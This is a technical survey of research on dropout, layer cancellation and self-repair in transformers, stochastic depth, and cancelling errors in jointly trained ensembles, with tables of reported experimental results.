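In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often have so much text that the model trains on it only once, in a single "epoch". Each batch is then new to the model, so memorising the quirks of earlier batches does little to improve its predictions. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in dropout rates in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Hinton and colleagues used a rate of 0.5 in 2012, and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1 several years later. The developers of more recent open models such as LLaMA do not report using dropout.

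Liu and colleagues tested whether pretraining is better without dropout. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, at rates of 0 and 0.3. In every case the loss on held-out text was lower without dropout. The Pythia models trained without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the BERT model trained without it was better at answering questions about a passage after further training. In the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 was less harmful than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35 per cent of training, as other researchers had recommended, was also worse than not using it.

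Liu and colleagues then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models, for example by giving one country another country's capital. One editing method, MEND, trains a helper network that turns the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. It succeeded slightly more often on models pretrained without dropout, if pretraining had run long enough. Another method, ReFT, changes the model's internal activity instead of its weights. It worked equally well on both kinds of model.

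Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit that changes one copy leaves others in place. This fits the redundancy that other researchers found in small networks, but Liu and colleagues did not look for the copies. The models trained with dropout were also worse overall, which might alone make them harder to edit. The training runs were short, and the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

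Dropout may come back into use where training text is scarce and has to be repeated many times. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for overfitting on repeated text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that hiding selected input tokens gives better results in mathematics and programming than dropping hidden units.

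### Adjacent layers that partly cancel

If dropout stops parts of a network from depending on each other, large models trained without it should show more mutual dependence. One possible example of such dependence is a pattern in how successive layers write to the same place.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part consists of many "heads" that gather information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a set of neurons that processes each token separately. A layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read:

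xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

where xᵢ is the stream before layer i and cᵢ is that layer's contribution. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of different layers by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if two contributions point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens. It usually fell between −0.15 and −0.3, with a low of −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned. When Patrawala and colleagues compared adjacent layers' contributions for different tokens, the similarity averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so chance cannot explain the pattern.

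If two layers' contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. Only 4 per cent of the second contribution's squared length lies along the direction of the first, so most of the second layer's output does not cancel the first's.

The cancellation develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and began to appear in the middle layers after 21 per cent, or about half a trillion tokens. It then became stronger and spread to more layers.

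To test whether the second layer responds directly to the first, Patrawala and colleagues added α times the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input, with α between −1 and 1. At α = 1, which doubles the contribution, the second layer opposed it more strongly. At α = −1, which removes it, the similarity became positive, so the second layer partly supplied what was missing. Between these extremes, the response was roughly linear. The second layer therefore responds at least partly to the first, not only to something earlier in the network that affects both.

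*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the outputs of most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to oppose the residual stream as a whole, not just the previous layer's output.

### Whether dropout explains the exceptions

Patrawala and colleagues did not find the cancellation in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest the architecture may be the reason, since both designs include dropout after the attention and MLP parts.

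Theory does not clearly predict how dropout affects mutual dependence between layers. Dropout penalises large contributions, which should discourage one layer from producing output that the next will cancel. But the networks that Helmbold and Long analysed used opposing weights to cancel the noise from dropout.

GPT-2 and Llama 3 also differ in size, training data, training length and layer design, and any of these could confound the comparison. A dropout block in a model's design does not show what rate its developers used, and a rate of zero turns the block off.

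*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured cancellation after leaving out each layer's average contribution and the five positions in the stream with the largest values, which can dominate the result. Adjacent layers in Phi-3-mini then did cancel, though weakly, with a similarity between −0.03 and −0.05. Llama-2-7B, whose design Phi-3 follows, was in the same range, and so were Mistral-7B and TinyLlama. If models with no reported dropout cancel this weakly too, dropout is not needed to explain Phi's weak cancellation. GPT-2 lacks the type of MLP that Dam and Gopalakrishnan show produces most of the opposition in newer models.

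A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, from the same starting weights and on the same batches, with dropout in only one of the runs. Researchers would then compare the cancellation in the two models with dropout switched off. They would need several pairs, each with different starting weights. They would also need to compare the models both at equal loss and after equal training, because dropout slows learning and the cancellation grows during training.

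For a model like OLMo 7B, each run would need at least half a trillion tokens. Dam and Gopalakrishnan used a much smaller design in which cancellation appeared within 5.7 billion tokens in all three runs, but the similarity was only about −0.03, so a reduction would be hard to detect. Liu and colleagues have released models trained with and without dropout, but these use the Pythia design, which has the same older type of MLP as GPT-2 and might not show the cancellation whether or not dropout is used.

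### Useful correction or harmful co-adaptation

Patrawala and colleagues interpret the cancellation as "propose-and-reject". One layer proposes several features, and the next, after gathering more context, removes those that do not fit. For example, at the last three digits of "1,808,202", a layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand".

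Some of their observations fit this reading. Cancellation was more frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends heavily on context, than at ordinary words such as "sustainability". It also increased with the amount of preceding text. They also calculated how a layer would respond to small changes in its input, and found that the layer fully reversed some of the main components of the previous contribution and reinforced others. However, they say they did not test the hypothesis itself.

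Dam and Gopalakrishnan replaced the previous layer's contribution with a random one of the same length and measured how strongly the next layer opposed it. In the six models with clear cancellation, this opposition to random contributions was enough to account for 55 to 70 per cent of the cancellation. Another 26 to 41 per cent came from extra opposition to anything resembling the previous layer's usual output. At most 12 per cent was specific to the previous layer's output for the particular token.

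They also divided each contribution into parts that raised the model's loss and parts that lowered it. A layer that rejects mistakes should oppose the harmful parts more, but in seven models the next MLP opposed both kinds almost equally. The test could have detected a difference, since it clearly showed one when the researchers added an artificial mechanism that removed a quarter of the most harmful parts.

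The result is less clear for models with weak cancellation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan had claimed that most of the effect is not specific to the content, but in three of these models general opposition accounted for only 40 to 50 per cent of it. This met a condition they had set in advance for refuting the claim. Even in these three models, random vectors resembling the previous layer's usual output met more opposition than that layer's actual contribution.

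The general opposition comes mainly from gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies its input by a gate value. When a gate is closed, this value is slightly negative, as low as −0.28 in one common design, so a neuron that would strengthen a pattern with its gate open slightly weakens it with its gate closed. These small effects add up because between 62 and 83 per cent of the gates are closed for any one token.

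Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued pretraining a small Qwen model while gradually changing its negative gate values to zero. The similarity between adjacent layers went from −0.18 to +0.02, while in an unmodified copy it ended at −0.17. Removing the negative values also made the model's predictions worse, so they made other copies' predictions equally worse in different ways. Those copies still showed the cancellation.

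There is therefore little evidence that the next layer evaluates the content, or that the cancellation is harmful. If the cancellation were harmful, removing it should improve the model. But small models trained from the start without negative gate values needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that ordinary ones reached after 5.7 billion. This does not prove that the cancellation itself is useful, because the negative values may help in other ways.

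An MLP's removal of content could still involve co-adaptation. Putting back what an MLP had removed did 1.3 to 3.5 times as much damage as adding an equally large contribution from another document. Dam and Gopalakrishnan point out that this would happen either if the removed content was wrong or if later layers had become tuned to its absence. Learner collusion is a poor comparison in either case, because ensemble members do not read each other's outputs, whereas the second layer here responds to what the first has written.

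### Self-repair without dropout

Language models also show the opposite of fragile dependence. When an experimenter removes one part, later parts often compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

An early example of attention heads backing each other up came from the small version of GPT-2. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When Kevin Wang and colleagues disabled these heads, other heads copied the name instead. The researchers suggested that GPT-2 had developed these backups because of dropout.

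McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, trained without dropout or random skipping of layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer. Later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

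McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout explanation. They have shown that self-repair can arise without dropout, so a network's robustness to losing parts does not prove that randomization caused that robustness. Dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and settling that would require a matching model trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, and that this "natural dropout" favours networks that keep working despite the damage.

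Alternatively, much of self-repair may be a side effect of how transformers work. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models as they processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair amounts to 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes more than made up for the head's lost contribution.

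Part of it is plain arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions count for more. If d is the change in the head's own contribution, and no other part responds, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · d

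Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though every other part behaves exactly as before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

They traced another part to a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head's output and have less to counteract once the head is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, so what looks like repair may be a weakening of that opposition.

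Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much this release depends on model size. They gave sentences like the one about Mary and John to six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to reduce its lead over the other name by 0.5. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up for only about a quarter of it. Heads that hold back the leading name normally reduced its lead by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had much more to release.

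Model size alone can therefore change how much damage removing a part does. Comparing GPT-2 with a much larger model trained without dropout would provide little evidence about dropout's effect, even if the larger model proved more fragile.

Removing parts one at a time can also miss backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by how much damage removing each one did, and eight known backup heads came near the bottom. They moved close to the top when the paper instead ranked heads by how much more important each became after the three main name-copying heads were removed.

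### Six neurons that can replace each other

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer. After the word "an", they promote words that begin with a vowel. Without them, the model's most likely continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial".

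Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how much removing neurons changed the predicted probabilities. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", disabling the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while disabling six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The six were also nearly sufficient. When they kept only these six of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the affected layers, plus four others that are active on most text, the median divergence was 0.053.

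They then tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts, with the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers still disabled apart from the four:

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect when it acts alone, but the others can replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". It is nearly the opposite of co-adaptation, because no neuron in the group is indispensable to the rest. It appeared in a family of models not reported to use dropout.

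The same model contains a much more fragile group, which copies names and other items from earlier in the text. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This could mean that the other neurons in the group are useless without that one, as in co-adaptation, or that it does nearly all the copying itself. Keeping that neuron and removing the others would help distinguish these explanations.

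## Stochastic depth and the random skipping of layers

Recent experiments support using stochastic depth in large language models more strongly than they support using dropout. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random during training, so it works only in networks that can run with a layer missing.

Most deep networks can do this because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The residual stream of a transformer is an example. With stochastic depth, layer i changes the stream x to

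xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + bᵢ · fᵢ(xᵢ)

where fᵢ(xᵢ) is the layer's own contribution, and bᵢ is 1 with probability qᵢ and 0 otherwise. When bᵢ is 0, the next layer still receives everything that earlier layers wrote to the stream and lacks only one contribution. In a network without skip connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so leaving out a layer gives the next one a kind of input it has never had before.

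Random skipping adds a penalty to the loss, much as dropout does. For squared loss, the approximation that Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, derive comes to

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)sᵢ

where sᵢ is the average squared change in the network's output when layer i is missing. The penalty discourages the network from relying heavily on any one layer, most strongly when qᵢ is one half. Like dropout's penalty, it does not depend on whether a layer's effect is good or bad. The approximation also has no term for losing two layers at once, so it cannot detect a pair that can replace each other.

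### A way to train deeper networks

When Gao Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, they mentioned co-adaptation in describing dropout but said that a different problem motivated their own work. In a network with hundreds of layers, the slope of the loss for an early weight is a product with a factor for every later layer. This product can shrink to almost nothing, and the early layers then barely learn. Training such networks also took weeks. Skipping layers leaves fewer factors in the product and reduces the amount of calculation.

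"Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" lowered the probability of keeping a block of layers evenly from 1 at the input to 0.5 at the last block, because later layers use the simple features that early ones detect. A 110-layer network then had about 40 of its 54 blocks active at a typical training step, and training took 25 per cent less time. Its error on CIFAR-10 images fell from 6.41 to 5.25 per cent. Without stochastic depth, a 1,202-layer network had an error of 6.67 per cent, worse than the 110-layer network's 6.41. With it, the error fell to 4.91 per cent. On ImageNet, stochastic depth made little difference: the error was 21.98 per cent with it and 21.78 without.

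Stochastic depth made the gradients in the first layer larger throughout training, as Huang and colleagues had intended. They also found that ordinary dropout gave practically no improvement in the 110-layer network. This suggests that stochastic depth helped that network in some way other than making individual neurons less co-adapted.

### Deleting layers from ordinary networks

Networks with skip connections can often lose a layer with little effect, even if they were never trained with layers missing. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 110-layer network without stochastic depth and then deleted its 54 blocks one at a time. Most deletions made no noticeable difference. A few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image mattered somewhat more. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting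 any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks provide 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact, whereas deleting a layer from VGG breaks its only path. They conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on each other.

The tolerance has limits. With ten random blocks deleted, the error was about 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for an intact network of this kind. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance, although the error roughly tripled. With 20 blocks deleted, performance dropped severely.

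They also deleted single blocks from a network trained with stochastic depth and found it only slightly more resilient than the ordinary one. But single deletions had done so little damage to the ordinary network that there was hardly any room for improvement. The benefit is clearer when many blocks are missing. Korol and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of network, could skip 20 of the 54 blocks in one trained with stochastic depth and lose only about 0.2 per cent accuracy, by choosing the blocks that mattered least individually.

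*FractalNet* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) offers a simpler explanation for why the deletions are harmless. If each layer changes the stream only a little, removing one has the same effect on later layers as adding a small amount of noise, which they may tolerate. On this view, deleting a layer is a poor test of whether the paths are independent.

Their own network has parallel columns of different depths instead of skip connections, and averages the columns' outputs wherever they meet. They trained it with drop-path, which randomly removes inputs to these averages and half the time leaves only one column running. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they intended to prevent co-adaptation, in particular the use of one path as an "anchor" and another to correct it. That arrangement is close to the pattern of opposing contributions between adjacent layers of language models.

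On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, drop-path and dropout together lowered the error from 35.3 to 28.2 per cent. The deepest column alone had an error of 29.1 per cent, so the other columns added little accuracy. When Larsson and colleagues enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, the two procedures no longer lowered the error. Making the columns self-sufficient apparently did not improve accuracy when there was no overfitting to prevent.

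Ordinary transformers also tolerate the removal of a single layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other had an almost imperceptible effect. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports a less even result for Llama-2-7B. For 21 of the 31 layers tested, removing that layer alone raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by less than 0.5.

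A small average drop in performance can hide serious damage to particular abilities. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from two models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge declined only gradually, but with two or three layers missing, the model no longer benefited much from longer reasoning on hard mathematics and science problems. The other model, s1.1-7B, sometimes repeated one line of a calculation over and over after losing a single layer. Further training on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore what Qwen3-8B had lost.

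### The cost of skipping layers in language models

The skip connection therefore explains much of a network's tolerance for losing one layer. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,400 training experiments on language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters to find out what stochastic depth adds and what drawbacks it has.

They first looked for the best learning settings at different skipping rates (1 − q). Dividing each surviving layer's contribution by q kept the best settings about the same at most rates. Otherwise, a badly chosen step size could make skipping look worse than it is.

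At constant rates, skipping always raised the loss. A better schedule started with no skipping in the first layer and the most in the last, and reduced all the rates to zero by the end of training. For layer i of n, counting from zero, at step t of T, the rate is roughly

r · i/(n − 1) · (1 − t/T)

where r is the highest rate. The average rate is r/4, so a maximum of 20 per cent saves about 5 per cent of the computation in the layers. The table gives the change in loss on held-out text compared with a model trained without skipping:

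| Computation saved | Skipping rate | 271M parameters | 503M parameters | 906M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Constant | +0.77% | +0.67% | +0.54% |
| 5% | Rises with depth, falls over time | +0.46% | +0.03% | −0.06% |
| 10% | Constant | +1.62% | +1.48% | +1.26% |
| 10% | Rises with depth, falls over time | +0.82% | +0.28% | +0.10% |
| 20% | Constant | +3.27% | +3.05% | +2.82% |
| 20% | Rises with depth, falls over time | +2.93% | +1.75% | +1.55% |

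The 906-million-parameter model reached a 0.06 per cent lower loss than its counterpart (1.951 against 1.953) with 5 per cent less computation. Only repeated runs from different starting weights could confirm such a small difference. Elhoushi and colleagues say that the 503-million-parameter model also beat its counterpart, but they report a loss that is 0.03 per cent higher. The evidence that the better schedule does little harm to the model is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the model.

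Larger models gave mixed results. With a maximum rate of 60 per cent, a model with 1.8 billion parameters had a 0.7 per cent lower loss than one trained without skipping, but it did worse on nine of 11 standard tests and matched it on the other two. With a maximum of 80 per cent, a model with 3.9 billion parameters had a slightly higher loss but did better on seven of the 11. Most of the test differences were small.

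Raising the rates during training instead of lowering them increased the loss of the 906-million-parameter model by 3.15 per cent when it saved 10 per cent of the computation. By contrast, in Mignacco and Mori's model of neurons that share noise, the best schedule raised the dropout rate over time. Stochastic depth therefore probably doesn't help these language models by removing shared noise, which is a smaller problem when every batch of text is new. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest two explanations that don't involve co-adaptation. Early skipping may make the network explore more widely, or the network may benefit from gradually growing deeper.

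### Removing layers after training

Stochastic depth had a much larger effect on what happened when Elhoushi and colleagues removed layers from the finished models. In one test they skipped every second layer. In another, called early exit, they stopped after three quarters of the layers and computed the prediction from the stream at that point. The table gives the damage as the increase in loss:

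| Parameters | Highest skipping rate in training | Loss of the full model | Damage from skipping every second layer | Damage from early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0 | 1.849 | 2.41 | 2.09 |
| 1.8 billion | 60% | 1.836 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.9 billion | 0 | 1.732 | 4.71 | 2.10 |
| 3.9 billion | 80% | 1.745 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 8.2 billion | 99% | 1.663 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. With all their layers, both 3.9-billion-parameter models typically gave that token a probability of about 17 or 18 per cent. With every second layer removed, the probability fell to 0.2 per cent in the ordinary model and 12 per cent in the one trained with stochastic depth. So an ordinary transformer can still predict well without almost any single layer, but not without half of them. These tests measured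 only next-token loss, so they do not show whether long reasoning would hold up as well.

All the models with skipping in this table used the schedule in which the rates fall to zero, so their robustness lasted through a final stage with hardly any skipping. In smaller models, this schedule gave early-exit results about as good as those from constant rates that saved the same amount of computation. But the rates fall gradually, and with a maximum of 80 per cent, the last layer's rate is still 8 per cent when a tenth of the training remains. The results do not show how long the robustness would last if training continued without any skipping.

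Early exit can also fail because the stream in the middle of a network is not yet in a form that the final step can use. Belrose and colleagues got much better predictions from the middle of ordinary models by using a separate "translator" for each layer. Elhoushi and colleagues similarly froze their smaller models and trained extra layers to convert the stream at each exit. Early exit still worked better in the models trained with stochastic depth, so the mismatch in form does not explain the whole difference.

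Alternatively, stochastic depth may move work to layers that are skipped less often. The last quarter of the layers in the 8.2-billion-parameter model reduce its loss by only 0.11. Those layers were often skipped early in training, so the network may have learned to do most of its work in earlier layers. In that case, early exit does little damage because the last layers contribute little, and the earlier layers could depend on each other as much as they would without stochastic depth. This explains less of the result for skipping every second layer, which also removes earlier layers that were skipped less often in training.

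### Which removals a network can tolerate

Elhoushi and colleagues also tried an alternating pattern, in which training could skip only every second layer. These models were the best at running with scattered layers missing, but at early exit they were no better than models trained without skipping. Early exit removes a run of consecutive layers, whereas the alternating pattern never removes two neighbouring layers together. Models trained with skipping in all layers, or with skipping that increased in later layers, did improve at early exit.

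Robustness therefore depends on which layer removals occurred during training. Sexual reproduction combines an allele with a wide range of its possible partners, but alternating skipping trains the network on only some of the possible combinations of layers, and the resulting robustness does not extend to a very different kind of removal.

The network apparently learned to work without a set of layers by training with many partial removals, even though the whole set was rarely skipped at once. In the 3.9-billion-parameter model, the ten layers that early exit removes were all skipped together for about 3 per cent of the text at the start of training. Halfway through, when their skipping rates had halved, that share was about 0.003 per cent.

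A comparison within layers suggests that some dependence is useful. In each transformer layer, the MLP reads the stream after the attention part has written to it. Elhoushi and colleagues skipped the two parts either together or separately, at a rate of 10 per cent. An active MLP always had its attention part when they skipped whole layers, but ran without it a tenth of the time when they skipped the parts separately.

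Skipping attention and MLPs separately gave slightly worse models than skipping whole layers, which suggests that dependence between the two parts isn't simply harmful. With 271 million parameters, the loss was 2.377 for separate skipping, 2.367 for whole layers and 2.294 without skipping. With 503 million parameters, the losses were 2.174, 2.170 and 2.110. Elhoushi and colleagues leave the cause open, but mention evidence that attention and MLPs work in tandem. If that is the reason, random skipping works better here when it preserves a useful dependence between them. The difference between the two skipping methods was less than half as large in the bigger model, so it may not matter much at the size of today's leading models.

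## Ensembles whose members collude, and a test of random removal

Each member of an ensemble produces its own answer, which can be right or wrong, unlike a layer or a neuron. Engineers can therefore train each member on its own error or train all of them on the error of their average. Comparing the two methods shows what happens when parts learn only from the performance of the whole.

Suppose an ensemble has M members, member j predicts fⱼ, the average prediction is f̄ and the right answer is y. With squared error, the two methods minimise

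independent training: (1/M) · Σ(fⱼ − y)²

joint training: (f̄ − y)²

With large networks, training the members of an ensemble jointly usually gives worse results on new data than training them separately. This is surprising because joint training directly optimizes the ensemble's average, which is the only output that matters to users.

### Individual error and diversity

A member's error is its distance from the average plus the error of the average:

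fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring the right side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y). The members' deviations from their own average add up to zero, so the cross term disappears when we average over all the members. Rearranging the rest gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) · Σ(fⱼ − y)² − (1/M) · Σ(fⱼ − f̄)²

In words, the ensemble error equals the mean individual error minus the diversity. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this result in 1994. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), later work extended it to a broad family of losses, including one based on the logarithm of the predicted probability.

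The table applies the formula to ensembles of two members when the right answer is 10:

| Predictions | Mean individual error | Diversity | Ensemble error | Error after removing one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 and 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 and 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 or 9 |

For the members that predict 15 and 5, diversity exactly offsets the individual error, so removing either member raises the ensemble's error from 0 to 25.

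*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cautions that more diversity is sure to help only if the members' other sources of error stay the same, and that methods of increasing diversity often change those too. The formula therefore doesn't show that diversity is a benefit in itself.

### How opposite errors arise

In joint training, the slope of the loss with respect to any member's prediction is 2(f̄ − y)/M, which is the same for every member and is zero when the average is right. In independent training, the slope is 2(fⱼ − y)/M, which depends only on the member's own error.

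Opposite errors can therefore arise even when training does not favour them. Suppose the target is 10 and two members both start by predicting 0, but the first responds three times as strongly as the second to each training step. Under joint training, both predictions rise until their average is 10. The first member has moved three times as far as the second, so they predict 15 and 5, and training stops. Under independent training, both would reach 10, though the second would take longer.

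Jeffares and colleagues describe the general case by writing each member's prediction as a shared prediction f plus an individual shift cⱼ. Any set of shifts whose average is y − f minimizes the joint loss. If f is already right, the shifts only have to cancel out, and they can be arbitrarily large.

To study what lies between the two methods, they blend the two losses:

L = (1 − β) · (mean individual error) + β · (ensemble error)

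Setting β to 0 gives independent training, and setting it to 1 gives joint training. If two members predict 10 + c and 10 − c and the right answer is 10, L is (1 − β)c². Any β below 1 penalises opposite shifts, though only slightly if β is close to 1. When β is 1, the size of the shifts doesn't affect the loss. When β is above 1, larger shifts lower the loss, so the loss has no minimum, and Jeffares and colleagues prove that this also happens with other losses.

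For squared error, they also show that training on the blended loss is equivalent to training each member separately towards a target that compensates for the ensemble's error. If the right answer is 10 and the ensemble predicts 11, each member's target is 9 when β is 0.75 and 1 when β is 0.99. They suggest that these extreme targets may explain why diversity rises steeply as β approaches 1.

### The experiments on collusion

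Jeffares and colleagues first compared the two methods on ImageNet. They trained eight types of ensemble from scratch and measured how often each one's top answer was correct on test images:

| Type of network | Members | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00% | 53.41% |
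| ShuffleNet V2 (full width) | 5 | 68.56% | 61.96% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |
| MobileNet V3 | 5 | 67.43% | 57.34% |
| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29% | 54.69% |

Independent training won every time, by between 4 and 14 percentage points.

They looked for collusion itself in a simpler setting, where small networks predicted a single number from tables of data. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 members on four data sets, with β between 0 and 1. On test data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and then rose sharply near 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error, which means the members were much further from their average than the average was from the right answer.

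In their second test, they looked for members whose predictions were consistently too high or too low. For each member, they calculated the average difference between its predictions and the ensemble's across the data set, and subtracted that from each of its predictions. These corrections add up to zero, so the ensemble's predictions stay the same. In the example, if one member were always 5 too high and the other always 5 too low, the correction would remove all the diversity. In the jointly trained ensembles, it removed about half. This is the best evidence of collusion, because constant offsets that cancel each other add no information about any particular case. The other half could be useful disagreement, or collusion that varies from case to case.

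In the third test, they removed 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members at random after training, and repeated this 100 times for each ensemble. The error rose sharply in ensembles trained with β near 1 and very little in the others.

This result adds less than it seems to, because for squared error the damage follows from the diversity. If k randomly chosen members remain out of M, the expected error is

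ensemble error + diversity · (M − k) / (k(M − 1))

With two members and one remaining, the fraction is 1, which gives the error of 25 in the example. With ten members and four remaining, the fraction is one sixth. An ensemble whose diversity has risen sharply must therefore be fragile, whether or not the diversity comes from collusion.

### Whether collusion explains the poor results

Jeffares and colleagues argue that collusion lowers the training loss without teaching the members anything that carries over to new data. On small photographs, the gap between training and test loss was indeed larger with joint training. The members' diversity rose early in training, and their individual errors fell only later.

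But the clearest evidence of collusion and the clearest evidence of poor performance come from different kinds of task. In the tasks with numerical answers, one member's overestimate can fully offset another's underestimate. The ImageNet ensembles averaged probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Two members that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the right category do as well together as two that both assign it 0.7, so some cancellation is possible while the ensemble is unsure. But if the average is 1, every member must assign a probability of 1. On one of the four numerical data sets, which concerned Facebook posts, diversity was also excessive, but collusion barely changed the test error. Jeffares and colleagues think a single feature held almost all the useful information, so there was little true diversity to lose.

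Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the explanation. They argue that if opposite shifts leave the ensemble error unchanged, the mean individual error must rise by exactly as much as the diversity. Colluding therefore doesn't reduce the ensemble error, even on the training data. Their argument is correct, and it contradicts the suggestion by Jeffares and colleagues that joint training has diversity as a second objective. But joint training doesn't penalise opposite shifts either, and the example of the two members with different responses shows that such shifts can arise without being rewarded.

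Özdogan and colleagues also report a success for joint training. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from brain recordings, which are so noisy that it helps to combine many recordings of the same sound. Their method averages the network's raw scores for all the recordings in a group and trains on the error of that average. With groups of 100, it identified 64.1 per cent of the sounds (averaged over the 39 types). A network trained on single recordings identified 11.3 per cent when they averaged its probabilities afterwards. Of the six methods tested, the joint method did best in six of seven comparisons. The exception was imagined digits, where it scored 41.8 per cent, compared with 52.6 for the network trained on single recordings.

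These results show that training on an average can work well. They provide less evidence about collusion, because a single network processes every recording. Any constant bias in that network would be the same for all the recordings in a group, so it could not cancel out. This design therefore rules out the simplest form of collusion, which accounted for about half of the diversity in the earlier experiments.

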